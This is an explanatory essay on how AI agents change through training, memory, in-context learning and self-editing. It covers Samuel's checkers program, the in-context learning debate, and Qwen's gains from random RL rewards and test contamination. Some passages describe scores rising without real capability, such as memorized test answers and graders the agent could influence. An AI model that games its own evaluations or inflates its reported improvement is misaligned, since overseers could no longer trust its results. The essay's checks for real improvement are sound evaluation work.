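# How training, remembering, learning and self-editing differ in AI agents, and when each is real improvement

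## Four kinds of change in an agent, and what counts as improvement

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as reading a file, running a command, looking at the result and trying again. People use agents to write programs, operate websites and carry out parts of scientific research. Many agents change with use, and researchers usually report the change as self-improvement. The term covers a developer retraining the model on records of its past work, an agent writing itself a note and reading it the next day, and an agent rewriting its own instructions. An agent can go through any of these changes and get better at its job, stay the same or get worse.

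Three parts of an agent can change. The weights are the numbers inside the model; training sets them and ordinary use leaves them alone. The harness is everything around the model, including the prompts, the tools and the control code. The memory store holds records outside the weights, which the harness later puts back into the context, meaning the text that the model reads when it produces an answer. Strictly speaking the memory store belongs to the harness, but it can change after every task while the rest stays the same, so it gets a letter of its own. Write W for the weights, M for the memory store and H for the remaining harness. Then

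J(W, H, M) = the agent's average score on a stated set of tasks, at a stated budget.

The budget limits what the agent may use on a task, measured in model calls, text processed, time or money. J means very little unless both the tasks and the budget are specified. An agent allowed ten attempts at a problem will usually outscore the same agent allowed one, even though W, H and M haven't changed.

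### Four words that answer different questions

Training is any procedure that updates W, whatever the result. Remembering means keeping a particular piece of information that the agent can retrieve later. That information is usually stored in M, though a model can also hold a fact in its weights. Learning is defined by its effect: experience changes the agent in a way that raises its score on cases it has not met. Self-editing is defined by who initiates the change, and it occurs when the agent itself proposes a lasting alteration to its program, prompts or training.

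Because the words answer different questions, one event can deserve several of them, or only one.

| Event | Training | Remembering | Learning | Self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains the model on scrambled text, and it gets no better at anything | yes | no | no | no |
| The agent saves a customer's address and finds it a week later | no | yes | no | no |
| The agent saves a note on how a website's search box works, and does better on searches it has never run | no | yes | yes | no |
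| The agent rewrites its standing instructions and does worse | no | no | no | yes |
| The agent writes practice problems, a script trains the model on them, and the agent does better on new problems | yes | no | yes | yes |

The website note is hard to classify. If it reads "always use the advanced search", it works much like an instruction, and writing it could count as a small self-edit. A workable test is what the agent changed. The agent is remembering when it saves a record through a procedure the developer fixed, and editing itself when it changes that procedure or the prompt that governs every task.

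A trained model can also seem to have learned when it is only remembering. If its earlier training data included a test's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well on that test by recalling the answers, but it may do no better on a new test.

### Samuel's checkers program

The distinction between remembering and learning is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel (1959) programmed a computer to play checkers with each ability separately and compared the results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

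The basic program ran on an IBM 704 and normally searched at least three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It then worked backward, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine.

In what Samuel called rote learning, the program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, each with the score that the look-ahead had produced. Suppose the program always searches three plies ahead. If a position at the end of that search is already on the tape, its stored score came from searching three plies further, so the program gets the benefit of a six-ply search with about the computation of a three-ply one. It then saves its starting position with the six-ply score, and a later game can build on that. Samuel also gave the program a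 way to forget. Each position had an age that rose by one whenever the program merged new positions into the tape and halved whenever the program used that position. The program deleted any position that passed a maximum age.

The tape eventually held a little over 53,000 positions. Using them, the program played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least twenty times as many positions.

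Generalization adjusted the scoring formula instead of storing positions. After each move, the program compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score the look-ahead now gave. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, and the features that had counted in the position's favor should have weighed more. If the later score was lower, those features should have weighed less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and set the coefficients from those correlations. Sixteen features were active at a time and 22 were in reserve. A feature that had the weakest correlation eight times went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

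The program practiced by playing itself. One side, Alpha, adjusted its formula during the game while the other, Beta, kept its formula fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After three losses, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero, on the assumption that its adjustments were going in the wrong direction. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha went from playing extremely poorly to playing nearly as well as a better-than-average player, yet it lost five of the last seven games. Alpha could improve and still lose because Beta inherited its gains, so a win rate against a changing opponent is a bad measure of progress. Samuel could measure progress better by switching the learning off, running the program through published games, and counting how many legal moves it rated below the master's move and how many above.

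The two procedures had nearly opposite strengths. With generalization, the program played the middle game well but the opening poorly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when the results of an action come late or a situation needs a specialized technique, and that generalization helps most when there are very many possible situations and the consequences come soon.

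In the terms above, the tape is M and the coefficients are W. Rote learning changed only M, so it is remembering, but the program also got better at games it had never played, because new games pass through old positions. It learned to the extent that positions recur, as they do in openings and endings. Changing the coefficients also affects play in positions that have never occurred before. Whether a case counts as new therefore depends on whether the unit is a game or a position, and a game the program has not played is a weaker test than a position it has not seen. The same problem arises with agents whose new tasks share most of their steps with old ones.

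Samuel supplied several parts of the program himself. He wrote the list of features because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He gave the program a sense of direction by slightly reducing a score for every ply it travels back, so that a quick win outranks a slow one. Several early attempts at learning failed because they lacked this. He also fixed the value of being ahead in pieces so that the program could not change it. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers and would learn only to play that game better. When the first series of games proved erratic, Samuel diagnosed the faults and rewrote several parts of the learning procedure. An agent today might propose such repairs to its own code, but in 1959 a person made them, so the program trained, remembered and learned without any self-editing.

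### Older definitions of learning

In the 1980s, most researchers in the field used Herbert Simon's 1983 definition of learning. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, reports that Simon counted as learning any adaptive change that lets a system do the same task, or tasks from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Under this broad definition, an agent that repeats yesterday's task faster has learned, even if it can't do anything new.

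Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the definition of learning that students still meet first: a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. The definition is useful in practice because anyone who claims that an agent has learned must specify E, T and P, and disagreements are often about T.

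Simon and Mitchell both define learning in terms of performance. Dietterich thought this "a maneuver to avoid talking about knowledge", and proposed separating gaining knowledge from making faster use of what one has. He started from Allen Newell's idea of describing a program as an ideal reasoner, which knows everything that follows from its premises, however long the derivation. LEX, a program for symbolic integration, began with all the standard operations and learned through practice rules of thumb for when to apply each one. An ideal reasoner with the same operations could already solve every problem that LEX could, so LEX had gained speed but no knowledge. Dietterich called this symbol-level learning. AQ11, by contrast, derived general rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. The diagnosis of a new plant can't be deduced from those examples, so AQ11 had gained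 knowledge that nobody had put into it.

Checkers and chess fit this scheme badly. Anyone who knows the rules knows, in principle, how to play perfectly, so by this scheme a program like Samuel's has only become faster, and so has a grandmaster after years of study. Dietterich found that unsatisfying, so he treated the part that knows the rules as separate from the store of judgments about good and bad positions, which does gain knowledge. Agents raise the same question of where to draw the boundary. When W stays fixed and M grows, the agent has changed but the model has not, so whether "it learned" is true depends on which of the two "it" refers to.

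A program can gain knowledge in Dietterich's sense without getting better at anything. He imagined a program that generates random strings, reads each as a sentence of logic where it can, and believes every sentence that does not contradict its earlier beliefs. Its knowledge grows by his definition, even though it receives no input from the world. An agent that fills its memory store with consistent but unchecked conclusions closely resembles this program.

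When the budget is limited, you also often can't tell from the score whether an agent knows more or works faster. Samuel's program saved search by storing positions, used the savings to search deeper, and played better. A rise in J can come from new knowledge, faster use of old knowledge, or, if the budget wasn't held fixed, a larger budget.

### The vocabulary of 2026

Recent surveys mostly classify changes by which part of the agent changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into updates to the model and updates to the scaffold, its term for the harness and its memory. It describes model updates as slower but more stable, and scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. It classes Samuel's program as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed the same while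 its play changed.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, add the environment and the improver to the list of things that can change. The improver is the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to the agent. They also distinguish revising an answer from improving an agent. An agent that criticizes and corrects its own draft produces a better draft, but unless something carries over to later runs, it starts the next task exactly as it started this one. Their other axis is the source of the feedback, which may be people, the environment, or other AI models, and may itself change over time.

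Sorting changes by component shows where to look for a change, but not whether it helped. Liu and colleagues define agent improvement as modifying parts of the system based on experience and feedback. Read literally, this includes modifications that make the agent worse, and they warn that a bad choice of target or feedback can degrade an agent's abilities. "Improvement" in this usage refers to a procedure, much as "training" does, whether or not the agent gets better. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with real or simulated bodies, has two standards for the same reason. A system meets the ordinary standard if it changes itself and reuses the changes over repeated cycles. The stricter standard also requires every change to pass a test of performance on later tasks, and many systems check their changes less strictly.

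*Agentic Evolution*, the Sico Team's survey of roughly 300 papers, found that failures to make a change last are more closely associated with how the system consolidates its experience than with the component that stores the result. This is some evidence that the component is not the best guide to what goes wrong.

Generalized Agent Iteration, another 2026 framework, is based on two questions: whether the improver is part of the agent, and whether the standard for accepting changes lies outside the agent. In Samuel's program, the improver is not part of the agent and the standard lies outside it. One of Samuel's footnotes explains why the second question matters so much. The program adjusted its formula so that its score for a position would match its score some moves later. Samuel saw that a formula that only counted the squares on the board would always produce matching scores but contain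 nothing about good play. The piece-advantage term, which the program could not alter, prevented this.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) allows changes to the improvement procedure itself, so it places the evaluator outside that procedure. The evaluator consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the procedure "cannot read, train on, or modify". The paper treats any component the agent uses while carrying out a task as part of the model or harness, and any component that serves only to produce or judge lasting changes as part of the improver. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that experiment write-ups record which component changed and which evaluation stayed fixed.

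An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agent with the highest score today may not build the strongest successors. This distinction matters for agents that rewrite their own code.

### Real improvement and how to check for it

Real improvement is a gain on fresh tasks of the intended kind, at equal cost, with no larger loss elsewhere. If primes mark the agent after the change, the first requirement is

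J(W′, H′, M′) > J(W, H, M),

where the tasks played no part in producing or choosing the change and both sides have the same budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses nearly the same inequality for robots, again under a fixed budget.

New tasks matter because an agent can do better on a repeated task just by remembering it. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a test built on games, arranges its comparisons in levels. At the lowest level, the agent replays a task, and the experimenters compare it with the agent before its first attempt. Higher levels use new instances of the same game, some equally difficult and some harder. If the agent improves only at the lowest level, memory alone could explain the gain.

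"Of the intended kind" excludes the give-away player, whose score rises on the wrong game. "No larger loss elsewhere" is harder to apply because someone must decide which old abilities count and how much. For example, a new instruction to test every program twice might catch more errors but leave long tasks unfinished. Whether that is a good trade depends on the work, and the developer should decide before seeing the scores.

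*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on programs that certify whether a change to an agent is an improvement. Let q be a proposed replacement for agent p, and let a certifier be a program that always halts and answers yes or no. The certifier is sound if it approves only replacements with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it approves all of them. For agents expressive enough to refer to themselves, no certifier is both, so any certifier must either approve some changes that aren't improvements or reject some that are. Anyone can still compute a score on a finite list of tasks with a time limit. The difficulty arises when a claim of improvement extends beyond those tasks, as nearly all such claims do.

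What remains is to rule out the other explanations of a higher score. Seven checks do most of this work:

- Held-out tasks: test the agent on tasks that nobody used to produce the change or to select it.
- Removal: run the agent again without the stored record or edit, and see how much of the gain goes with it.
- Swap: replace the stored content with irrelevant content of equal length, to see whether the content mattered.
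- Equal budget: allow the old and new versions the same calls, text, time and money.
- Repeated runs: run each version several times, because an unchanged agent can also score differently from one run to the next.
- Retention of old skills: test again what the agent could do before the change.
- Independent grading: leave the scoring to a person or program that neither the agent nor its improver can influence.

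## Examples in a prompt: whether a model with fixed weights can learn

Putting examples before a question can change a language model's answer while its weights, harness and memory store stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a model given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12. The examples follow the rule a + b + 1, which the prompt never states.

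The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the numbers for each token, and a small neural network then transforms the result. When the model chooses what follows the last equals sign, the numbers at that position depend on the two earlier sums as well as on 8 and 3. The weights are the same as they would be without the examples. If you delete the two sums and ask again, the answer should go back to 11. The effect ends with the context, unless the harness saves the text in a memory store.

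### The dispute over the word

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding successful actions. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued against calling models with fixed weights learners. He said that an intelligent system learns continually from the results of its own actions, and that language models stop learning when their training stops. Patel replied in an essay the next month that models already adapt flexibly within a context, and might learn over much longer periods if information could pass from one context to the next.

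de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, raises a related objection. A conventional learner encodes what it observes, for example by updating its weights, and then uses that knowledge on new cases. A language model reads the examples but doesn't encode them, and has to read them again for every question.

Other researchers use "learning" more broadly. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies it to any ability of a model to adapt to a given context. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe models as learning from rewards without any weight update. Given a question, their system finds similar ones without solutions. The model answers each of these eight times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The model then reads whether each attempt matched, writes a correction, and answers the original question with all this text in its context. On the 2024 AIME,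 a mathematics competition, the method raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 7.9% to 18.8%. Random or dissimilar questions helped less, so the content of the questions mattered. But the method also makes many more model calls than the baseline, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. More text could also lower accuracy. Another model, Qwen3-8B, fell below its starting score on one test after six rounds and again after ten.

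Much of the dispute is about how long a change has to last. If learning is defined by its effect on new cases, duration is a separate matter. Samuel's checkers program would have learned its openings even if someone had erased the tape that evening. Sutton's complaint doesn't settle whether the examples taught the model anything, but it still matters in practice, because an agent that needs reteaching every morning is much less useful than one that keeps what it learned.

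### A context as a temporary change of weights

One argument that a model with fixed weights can learn comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025). In *Learning without training*, they prove that a context has exactly the same effect on a layer as a certain change to that layer's weights. The core of the proof takes a few lines.

Consider one layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W (here W is only that layer's matrix). Let a be the input when the model reads the question alone, and a + d the input when the context comes first, so d is the shift the context causes. With the context, the layer computes

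W(a + d) = Wa + Wd.

Now remove the context and look for a matrix D that makes up for it, so that (W + D)a = W(a + d). Since (W + D)a = Wa + Da, this requires Da = Wd. Many matrices satisfy this when a isn't zero. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

D = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|².

To check it, multiply by a. Because aᵀa = |a|², the right-hand side becomes Wd, as required.

If W is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), the layer outputs (1, 1) with the context. The formula gives a D with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + D has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Without the context, the layer's input is (1, 0), and W + D also turns it into (1, 1). Everything later in the model therefore receives the same numbers and produces the same answer.

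Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the model never computes D. They tested the full formula, with a correction for every layer, on a ten-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships. The outputs with the context and with the altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the text and to later layers.

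However, the identity can't establish that the model has learned, because it also holds when the model has learned nothing. Suppose the context is a shopping list unrelated to the question, and it shifts the input by d = (0, −5). The formula then gives a D with rows (0, 0) and (−5, 0), and the equivalence is just as exact. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, which learns nothing from a prompt. The identity shows where a change in the weights could be made and that a context can have the same effect, but not whether that change is an improvement.

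D also depends on the question. In the example, D doesn't shift the input (0, 1) of a second question, because D times (0, 1) is zero. If the context shifts that input by (1, 0), the question needs its own patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the two patches serves both questions, but it also fixes the shift for every other input. The input (1, 1), for example, must shift by (1, 1), even if the context would have shifted it differently. Ordinary training leaves one set of weights for all questions, but in general no single set of weights exactly reproduces a context's effect on every question. Dherin and colleagues approximated such a set by fitting a single patch to up to 100 sample questions. In a one-layer model, the patch worked fairly well on questions outside the sample.

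They also show that the implicit updates, one for each token the model reads, have the form of gradient descent, the standard method of training. They concede that this form is almost automatic, since anyone can write a sequence of additive updates as gradient descent on a loss made to fit. A stronger result is that, in a simplified model with specially chosen weights, reading the examples is equivalent to one real step of gradient descent on the prediction error. In a trained model, the implicit updates also reduced the error on new inputs about as fast as real training on the same examples, and pointed in much the same direction. This is evidence of learning, though only for models built to fit lines. When the experimenters replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design, the identity still held but the updates never settled down.

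### Recognizing a rule or learning one

Examples can raise a model's score by teaching it a rule or by prompting it to use one it has already learned. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative by chance, and accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the available labels. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that good reviews counted as negative. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings, while the largest ones followed the flipped labels often enough to score below chance against the true labels. The large models learned from the prompt only that the labels were swapped, because they could already tell good reviews from bad ones.

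Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave a theoretical version of this view. If a model's training text mixes many hidden tasks, a few examples are enough for it to work out which one it faces, so it is mostly identifying a task rather than learning one. Wang (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, similarly found that models tend to apply whichever function from their training gives a low error in the new context.

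Identifying and learning are less distinct than they sound. Ordinary linear regression also picks one line out of a family fixed in advance, and most people would say that it learns the slope. The word "recognized" fits a model that picks one of ten familiar tasks, but not one that picks one rule out of billions, most of which it has never used. The size of the family matters, and so does how much of it the model has already seen.

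De Wynter tried to exclude prior knowledge by building nine tasks from artificial strings and symbols, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another reversed, and whether a series of moves leads through a maze. De Wynter tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) with 0 to 100 examples and several kinds of instructions, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Some test cases came from the same random process as the examples, and others came from processes increasingly unlike it.

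Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually give. At the best setting for each task, the four models averaged 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string, 61% on reversal, 63% on the maze and 16% on adding up a vending machine's balance. All but the last are yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gives 50%. With two examples and no instructions, the average on the even-zeros task was only 16%, because de Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. Part of the improvement from extra examples therefore comes from the model picking up the answer format.

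Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples, but with enough examples accuracy was nearly as high as with the real instructions, so the improvement came from the examples and not the wording. In another test, GPT-4o saw only examples whose answer was "no", and did at least as well on average as with a mix of answers. Such examples don't show what separates "yes" from "no", so the model can't have learned the whole rule from their labels.

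Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form. That conclusion depends on a demanding definition, which requires a learner to do well on cases from any distribution. In Leslie Valiant's original framework, the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter also reports that simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks, but those methods were trained on 2,000 examples each. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expected them to do better.

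*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) did include one, GPT-5. The paper draws rules at random from the 78,786 that a three-state machine can follow on a three-letter alphabet. In one task, the machine prints a 0 or 1 after each letter of a 30-letter sequence, and the model must supply the last digit. GPT-5 got 83.6% right. A program that finds where the last few symbols appeared earlier in the sequence and predicts from what followed them got 93.5%, and one that tries every possible three-state machine got 96.4%.

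Telling GPT-5 that the rule was a three-state machine raised its score to 96.7%, whereas asking it to reason step by step without that information had made no difference. GPT-5 could find the right rule once it knew the family, but it often failed to work out what kind of rule to look for from the sequence alone. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the family is too small to guarantee that every rule was new to the models. This problem is bigger for an agent playing a well-known video game, because it may already know the game's secrets.

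### Rules invented for the test

The safest way to rule out recall is to test the model on invented material. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts containing invented laws, altered facts or obscure specialist material, with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. This is a clean removal test because nearly all of that success came from the context.

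The scores are low partly because a solution had to meet every one of about 17 criteria to pass. In one task, a user of an invented drone-delivery system asks to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as missing from the manual, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace. The models scored lowest, 11.8%, on tasks that required discovering a law from data or working inside a simulated environment. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve ways of helping models with the same tasks and found limited gains over supplying the whole context.

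*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models can learn a structure from a prompt and still have difficulty using it. Most of the leading models tested predicted the next item in sequences from an unfamiliar layout reasonably well, but none, including GPT-5, fully solved a task that required them to use the layout.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt uses four invented word endings, for instance "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must give the word for many big wugs. Applying the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings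 change with every prompt, so no model can have memorized them.

Of 17 models, eight strongly preferred the correct form, six strongly preferred the copy, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the difference: Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, applied the rule. Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' access to individual words in the prompt. Blocking the word "many" in the question had the largest effect on the models that applied the rule, while blocking the ending of the nearest example had the largest effect on those that copied. The models that applied the rule had combined definitions from different parts of the prompt to produce a form they had never seen. That is learning by the ordinary test of whether a learner can handle new cases, even though stacking endings is a familiar kind of rule and what the models learned is lost when the prompt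 is gone.

The ability comes from training. Yang and colleagues continued training a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on ordinary text in which 3% of the documents defined word endings and then asked about them. The model went from copying to producing the correct form almost every time, even with endings and words that were not in those documents. Similar training brought five larger models to nearly perfect scores, but none improved reliably on other tests of combining rules, and two got worse on one of them. In a separate experiment, exercises in following made-up definitions raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on two unfamiliar classification tasks with invented labels, but did not improve results on the word endings.

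## Qwen trained on random rewards: weight updates that teach little

Training can raise a model's score without teaching it much. In 2025, researchers trained several models on math problems and rewarded their answers at random. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained about 21 percentage points on a standard test. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the model recalled answers, changed its habits or learned something.

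### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way of training models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16. The program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO, the most common algorithm, sets the direction and size of each change by the answer's advantage:

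Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. Suppose one answer out of four is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

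If a coin toss sets each reward, the advantages in a group still add up to zero, and every answer has the same chance of being rewarded, so each answer's average advantage is zero. Random rewards don't favor right answers even when most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalized answers are then right too. Single updates still move the weights in random directions, so a run can drift, but there is no average push toward better answers unless another part of the algorithm adds one.

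*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, gives a more general rule. If a grader rewards a fraction a of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of the right ones, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. For a coin toss, a and b are both 0.5, so the useful signal is zero. But training can still work when the grader makes many mistakes. In one experiment in the survey, the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%.

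### The gains on MATH-500

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion weights, in separate runs with five kinds of reward. Each run lasted 300 steps and used problems separate from the MATH-500 test, on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
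| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The advantage of correct rewards was also clearer on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen's score, and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data, the rewards that didn't depend on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

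Much of the gain on MATH-500 came with an increase in answers containing Python code. Before the training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, although the model had no way to run it. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, which was correct to 14 decimal places. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added about ten points, or nearly half the gain.

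Prompting can bring out the same habit without changing the weights. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 15.0 points higher. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacked the habit, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text that raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.

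The starting score was therefore too low to be a fair baseline. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question. The untrained model scored much higher without the template, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level. Format also explained much of the apparent learning from randomly labeled examples in prompts.

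### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards could strengthen one habit over another because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much the model can change in one round. Clipping depends on R, a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual setting, clipping removes any push that would take R further above 1.2 or further below 0.8.

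With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while R, the new probability divided by the old one, stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, so the average push is down. Below 0.8, the average push is up. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024. Clipping can therefore make common choices more common while rare ones stay rare. This helps a model whose common habits are good, which would explain why Qwen improved and other models didn't.

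Shao and colleagues offered this as a conjecture in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they make it the main explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. Shao and colleagues saw no dependable improvement over 650 steps with clipping off, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues used the same settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

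That calculation is weaker than it looks because it compares only the typical sizes of the two effects. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, but a small push that always favors the same tokens can add up. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that a model can gain without it. It is harder to tell whether clipping raises the average gain, because results vary so much between runs by chance.

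### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases, against 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, against 2.4% for Llama. When one prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen generated the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and the answer, 7. Llama generated a different problem, about divisors.

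Some endings are easy to guess, so the comparison with Llama serves as a control. A newer test, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, provides a second control, and both models reproduced 0% of its problems. Qwen reproduced 20% of the 2024 AIME problems and none from the 2025 AIME. These results are strong evidence of contamination, but they don't show how much of the gain from random rewards came from recalled answers.

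To find out, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator of fresh problems. It builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The results are often long decimals, which the model would rarely match exactly, so the correct reward gives partial credit:

r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the right one (a tiny added constant prevents division by zero). If the right answer is 100 and the model says 100.2, it loses 0.1 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, and earns 0.899.

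Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when the grader rewarded wrong answers and penalized correct ones. Bad rewards brought small, unsteady gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to format, but these gains faded on ten-step problems.

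Besides being new, these problems are long calculations, which leave less room for a better choice of method than the competition problems in MATH-500. A useful habit could therefore help on MATH-500 but not here. The experiment shows that random rewards didn't make Qwen better at unfamiliar calculations, but it can't by itself show whether the gains on MATH-500 came from recalled answers or better habits.

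Contamination and clipping can also act together. Wu and colleagues point out that a memorized answer usually has a high probability already, and clipping favors high probabilities. In the ten-step calculations, typical tokens had a probability near 0.5, where clipping adds little. On this account, the model mainly had to learn the answer format before it could produce the answers it had memorized.

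### Memorization inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of question and answer. In Llama, both rose. There is no obvious reason why better reasoning would make a model worse at predicting the questions.

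They then tested the effect of undoing some of the weight changes. They treated the questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. The trained model scored 98% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, but only 86% after they restored the original weights in the small neural networks of layers 18 to 20. Its score on a set of LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70% after the same change.

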